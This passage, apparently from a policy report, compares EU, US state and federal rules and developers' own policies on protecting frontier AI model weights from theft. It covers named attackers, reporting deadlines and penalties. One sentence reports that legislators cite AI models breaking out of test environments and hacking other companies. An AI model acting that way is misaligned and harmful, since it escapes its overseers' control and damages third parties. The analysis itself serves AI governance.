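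Article 78 requires the authorities to keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, to request only what is strictly necessary, and to protect what they obtain with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". The Commission must therefore meet a standard almost as vague as the one it enforces. Providers could reasonably ask which attackers the Office's own systems can withstand. If a provider must protect its weights from foreign intelligence services, the Office should not store a detailed account of that protection on a system designed to stop ordinary criminals.

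The same duties apply to outside experts. According to the European Commission, members of the scientific panel have signed confidentiality declarations, and most of them work in academia. These declarations do not secure the university laptops they may use for the work. Before appointing any evaluator, the Commission must assess whether that person has suitable security protocols. It could also require evaluators to read sensitive documents only on the Commission's own machines.

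Formal proceedings allow more people to read confidential documents. After the Commission sends a provider its preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the file, which may contain documents from other companies, such as a victim or a cloud operator. Only named outside advisers may read the unredacted versions, and they may not share the contents with the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document altogether. Companies must identify their own secrets when asked, or the Commission may assume that a document contains none.

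How long the Office keeps its files also matters. Article 78 requires it to delete data it no longer needs, but the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and longer if the conduct continued, so the Office has a reason to keep evidence. It could keep its own conclusions and a digital fingerprint of each sensitive document, and leave the document itself with the provider. If a dispute arose four years later, the provider would have to produce the original, and the Office could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had changed it.

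## How United States rules and developers' own policies compare

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies, so the same model can be subject to Article 55, US state law and its developer's own policy.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has passed no equivalent, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. NIST, the US standards agency, has also proposed AI versions of its catalogue of security controls.

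Developers publish policies on how they will handle models with dangerous abilities. They revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

| Rule or policy | Attacker to stop | Assets covered | What triggers stricter security | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
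| EU AI Act and the Code | Act: none. Code: non-state groups, insiders and others the provider expects | Model and its physical infrastructure | The model's abilities | AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | None | Unreleased weights | Thresholds the developer sets | Attorney General, by suing | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | Unreleased weights | Thresholds the developer sets | New state office; Attorney General, by suing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
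| NIST overlays (2025 proposal) | None | AI systems, including developers' own | The organisation's risk assessment | Nobody | Nothing, as they are voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No binding federal standard | Frontier models; theft of weights is an incident in the July text | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Left to the approval process | Advanced models | Left to the approval process | Independent verification organisations | No approval, so no release |
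| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Left to government standards | Frontier models, including those in internal use | Left to government standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Civil penalties; orders blocking release |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Most non-state attackers; not states that target it | Weights | Dangerous abilities | Mainly the company | No penalty in the policy |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | None | Weights and related systems | "High" or "Critical" abilities | The company, with outside security audits | No penalty in the policy |
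| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Those matched to RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 | Weights | Dangerous abilities | Mainly the company | No penalty in the policy |
| Meta (February 2025) | None | Its most dangerous models | "Critical" risk | The company | No penalty in the policy |

### Fewer models fall under the state laws

Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Their security clause binds only developers that, together with affiliated companies, have annual revenue above $500 million. The hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens used 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so Article 55 covers its weights but neither state law does. It would have needed about 42 trillion tokens to cross the states' threshold.

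The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions. For now, a developer that finds a more efficient way to train could have a very dangerous model that the state laws don't cover.

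### California and New York enforce the developer's own promise

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The clause covers sabotage as well as theft, but it leaves out training methods, data and buildings, and the law doesn't specify how skilled the attackers might be.

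The RAISE Act contains the same clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires slightly more detail than California's law. The developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" security, rather than how it "approaches" it.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty in either state, even if no one steals anything. This gives a voluntary promise legal force, which the Code does less directly. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "use industry-standard security" is much harder to breach than a commitment to "protect weights from criminal groups". A developer can also weaken its framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

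California courts can impose at most $1 million per violation, a small penalty for companies of this size. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover.

The largest gap concerns thefts of weights that have not yet hurt anyone. California and New York count unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a signatory of the Code learns on 1 June that criminals have copied its weights, it must report this to the AI Office by 6 June, but neither state requires a report of the theft alone. If it learns on 1 September that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital and that a patient died as a result, it then has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which includes damage to property, but only to identify which employees the law protects.

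Neither state routinely inspects developers' security. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers may also redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity. They must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send it to the state.

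New York may become the stricter of the two. Its law creates a developer-funded office within the Department of Financial Services and lets that office write rules. The department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law expressly mentions further reporting and publication requirements, so the office could probably make developers disclose which attackers they prepare for. Its power to require developers to prepare for a minimum level of attacker is more doubtful, because it can only make rules that implement the law.

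### NIST's controls for AI

Thiergart and colleagues used NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, for their draft SL5 standard. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays that would adapt the catalogue to five situations: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The last is the most relevant to weights because it concerns the places where companies build and store models.

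An overlay of this kind would not specify which attacker the finished system must stop, and it would be voluntary for private companies. It could still gain some legal force through the states, because both state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. If a developer writes "we follow NIST's overlay for AI developers", the Attorney General can enforce that promise.

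Congress has considered strengthening the basis for this work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that followed a White House order on AI security. The draft would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write standards on matters such as model tampering and supply-chain threats, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. These standards would also be voluntary.

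### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of Trahan's work with the same Republican co-sponsor. Its July 2026 text closes the gap in the state laws by treating any unauthorised access, copying or modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that text, adds that a federal watchdog would report each year on whether auditors remain independent of the developers they audit.

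Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards. According to Roll Call, the earlier Great American AI Act would have required licensed outside organisations to check twice a year whether a developer complied and whether its framework was adequate. The framework would have covered the security of nonpublic weights, with liability of up to $1 million a day for violations. Letting an outside body judge a framework inadequate is an advance on SB 53, under which a developer can comply fully with a poor framework.

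The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration has also given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use would avoid the EU's dispute over whether its law covers unreleased models. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous models. But most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

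These proposals are concerned more with what models do than with theft of the models. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act justify it by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. The draft's liability rule likewise concerns what a model does to third parties without its developer intending it. A government standard could cover the protection of weights, depending on how the regulator wrote it.

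The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch, in which the government sets and enforces the standards, aims to protect against state attackers, among other goals. They rank a scheme that authorises developers to sell to the federal government second for both security and compliance, industry-run certification third, and self-regulation last, though self-regulation costs companies the least. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall somewhere between the strictest regime and self-regulation, because the company writes the standard and the government enforces it.

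### What developers promise, and what they leave out

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had the most explicit list of attackers. Anthropic promised to protect models with certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, from criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers. The policy excluded states that target the company specifically and a few other groups with comparable resources. It also excluded sophisticated insiders, including employees who already have access to systems that process weights. Anthropic changed how the policy treated insiders shortly before it first applied this level of security to a model.

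Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required protection against attacks by states for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped the promise to hold back models whenever adequate safeguards were not ready. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible, and planned research into much stronger security. Although the commitment became looser, Anthropic's security practices did not necessarily weaken, since its risk report from the same month describes at least one control that RAND places at SL4.

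OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" ability in a field such as biology or hacking. It lists controls such as restricted access and independent audits but does not specify a class of attacker, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI claims to stop a criminal syndicate or only a lone hacker. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt development until it had defined sufficient safeguards. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

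Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or states. The company presents these levels as advice for the whole industry, and whether it adopts them itself may depend on what other developers do. In 2025 it also extended the framework's safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

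Meta's February 2025 framework does not specify which attackers its models should be protected against. For the most dangerous category of model, Meta promises protection against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial limit is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which addresses harm to the public and binds Meta even though it did not sign the Code.

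Two of these policies fall below the Code's minimum, although both companies signed the Code. The Code requires protection against outside attackers far more capable than those SL2 is meant to stop. It also counts senior researchers as insiders to protect against, and Anthropic's 2025 exclusion would have left most of them out. Neither company could meet the Code by copying those parts of its public policy into its Security Goal. Each company submits its goal to the AI Office in the Model Report, so the goal may well be stricter than anything the public has seen.

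### One model under every regime

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. That takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for both the EU AI Act and the US state laws to apply. The model finds software flaws better than any open-weight model. Its developer promises to protect the weights from criminal groups and insiders, but expressly not from the most capable nation-states.

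A developer can comply with California's SB 53 by describing its security practices, even if they don't cover attacks by foreign governments. Such a developer would not break its commitments if a foreign intelligence service stole the model's weights. It would break them, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million, if a criminal gang stole the weights because the developer had skipped a control described in its framework. The result would be the same in New York in 2027, with a higher maximum penalty for repeated violations.

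NIST's overlays would provide no basis for judging the promise, because they don't specify an attacker to compare it with. The FRONTIER Act would set no federal standard for the developer to meet, though the July text would require the developer to treat the state's theft as a critical safety incident. Under the other two bills, the outcome would depend on what the government demanded.

Whether the promise is adequate would depend on which other developer's policy is applied. It roughly matches what Anthropic offered in May 2025, with stronger protection against insiders. It exceeds what Google DeepMind recommends for a model that is dangerous only because it can help with cyberattacks, but would fall short if the model could also automate AI research. Neither OpenAI's list of controls nor Meta's test of what is practicable would settle the question.

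As written, the promise probably does not satisfy the Code. The Security Goal must include any attacker the provider expects, and intelligence services have an obvious use for a model that finds software flaws. The developer's best response would be to add protection from ordinary state operations, which is RAND's SL4. It could still exclude the top-priority operations of the strongest states, which SL5 addresses, since "adequate" protection can hardly require a defence that nobody yet knows how to build.

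That argument has a limit, because signatories must also keep the risk from theft acceptable. If the most capable states are likely to steal the model and the result would be disastrous, the developer can't solve the problem by leaving those states off its list of attackers to defend against. It might have to keep the model on an isolated network or delay training it.

### Whether one security programme can satisfy them all

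A developer can mostly use the same technical controls to satisfy each set of rules, because the rules cover the same weights on the same servers. Controls built for the most capable attacker that any of the rules specify are usually enough for the rest. The developer could also require its staff to report any unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours. That would meet both the Code's five-day deadline and New York's deadline, with a faster procedure for cases in which both states require a report within 24 hours because lives are in immediate danger.

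METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that one document can address both EU and US requirements. METR based it mainly on the Code, added the requirements of SB 53 in November 2025, and marked which passages come from which source. One tier covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours, and the framework requires SL3 before the developer builds such a model. METR does not consider the example state of the art, or sufficient to make risks acceptable.

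Companies have begun to explain how their own policies relate to regulation. By 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start fining providers, OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. This is OpenAI's own account, and the AI Office can disagree with it. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, which covers the protection of model weights, and kept its older policy as a separate, voluntary document. The separation matters in California because the penalty applies to the legal framework, and a company can loosen a voluntary policy without breaking the law.

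Developers can combine the security controls more easily than the paperwork. California asks for a public document, from which the developer may cut sensitive details, while the AI Office asks for an unredacted report in confidence. Because every published promise becomes enforceable in California, lawyers will tend to favour a modest public document and a much fuller private one. Both states can accept a federal incident report in place of their own once they have designated the federal rules as equivalent, but neither has a similar arrangement for reports to the AI Office.

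### Do companies now set the state of the art?

Under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures should often be at least state of the art. Only a few companies protect models of this kind, so a regulator will naturally judge the state of the art by what those companies do. This could be circular. If the leading developers all decide that state attackers are out of scope, that exclusion becomes normal, and each company can cite the others as evidence that its own protection is adequate. OpenAI's clause on competitors and Google DeepMind's hesitation to act alone make a shared decline in protection more plausible.

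Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made a broader version of this objection in a September letter to the Senate. They want the government to set binding standards and argue that neither lawmakers nor the public can currently tell whether companies keep their own security commitments.

Defenders of relying on industry practice usually argue that regulators elsewhere also start from it. Senator Scott Wiener's office says that SB 53, which he wrote, "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. Practitioners know which controls work at scale, and a rule written without them may require controls that fail in a real data centre. Mitch and colleagues accept this advantage, but they also expect an industry-run scheme to adopt weaker standards so that more companies join.

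A regulator can start from industry practice and still require more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios that would have received the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied such radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. Similarly, the Code's definition of the state of the art, as quoted by METR, places it at the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice", so a survey of company policies cannot determine what it is.

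The AI Office could avoid much of this circularity by treating a company's use of a security measure as evidence that the measure is feasible, without treating its later withdrawal as evidence against that. If one developer enforces a limit on outgoing data in hardware, that is good evidence that others could too. The evidence still holds if the developer later deletes the promise from its policy, because the technique still exists. Companies might respond by publishing less, but signatories would still have to describe their security measures in the Model Report.

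The standard also changes with knowledge from outside the companies' policies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography in early December 2026, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider that kept vulnerable encryption after that warning could not justify doing so by showing that its competitors had done the same.
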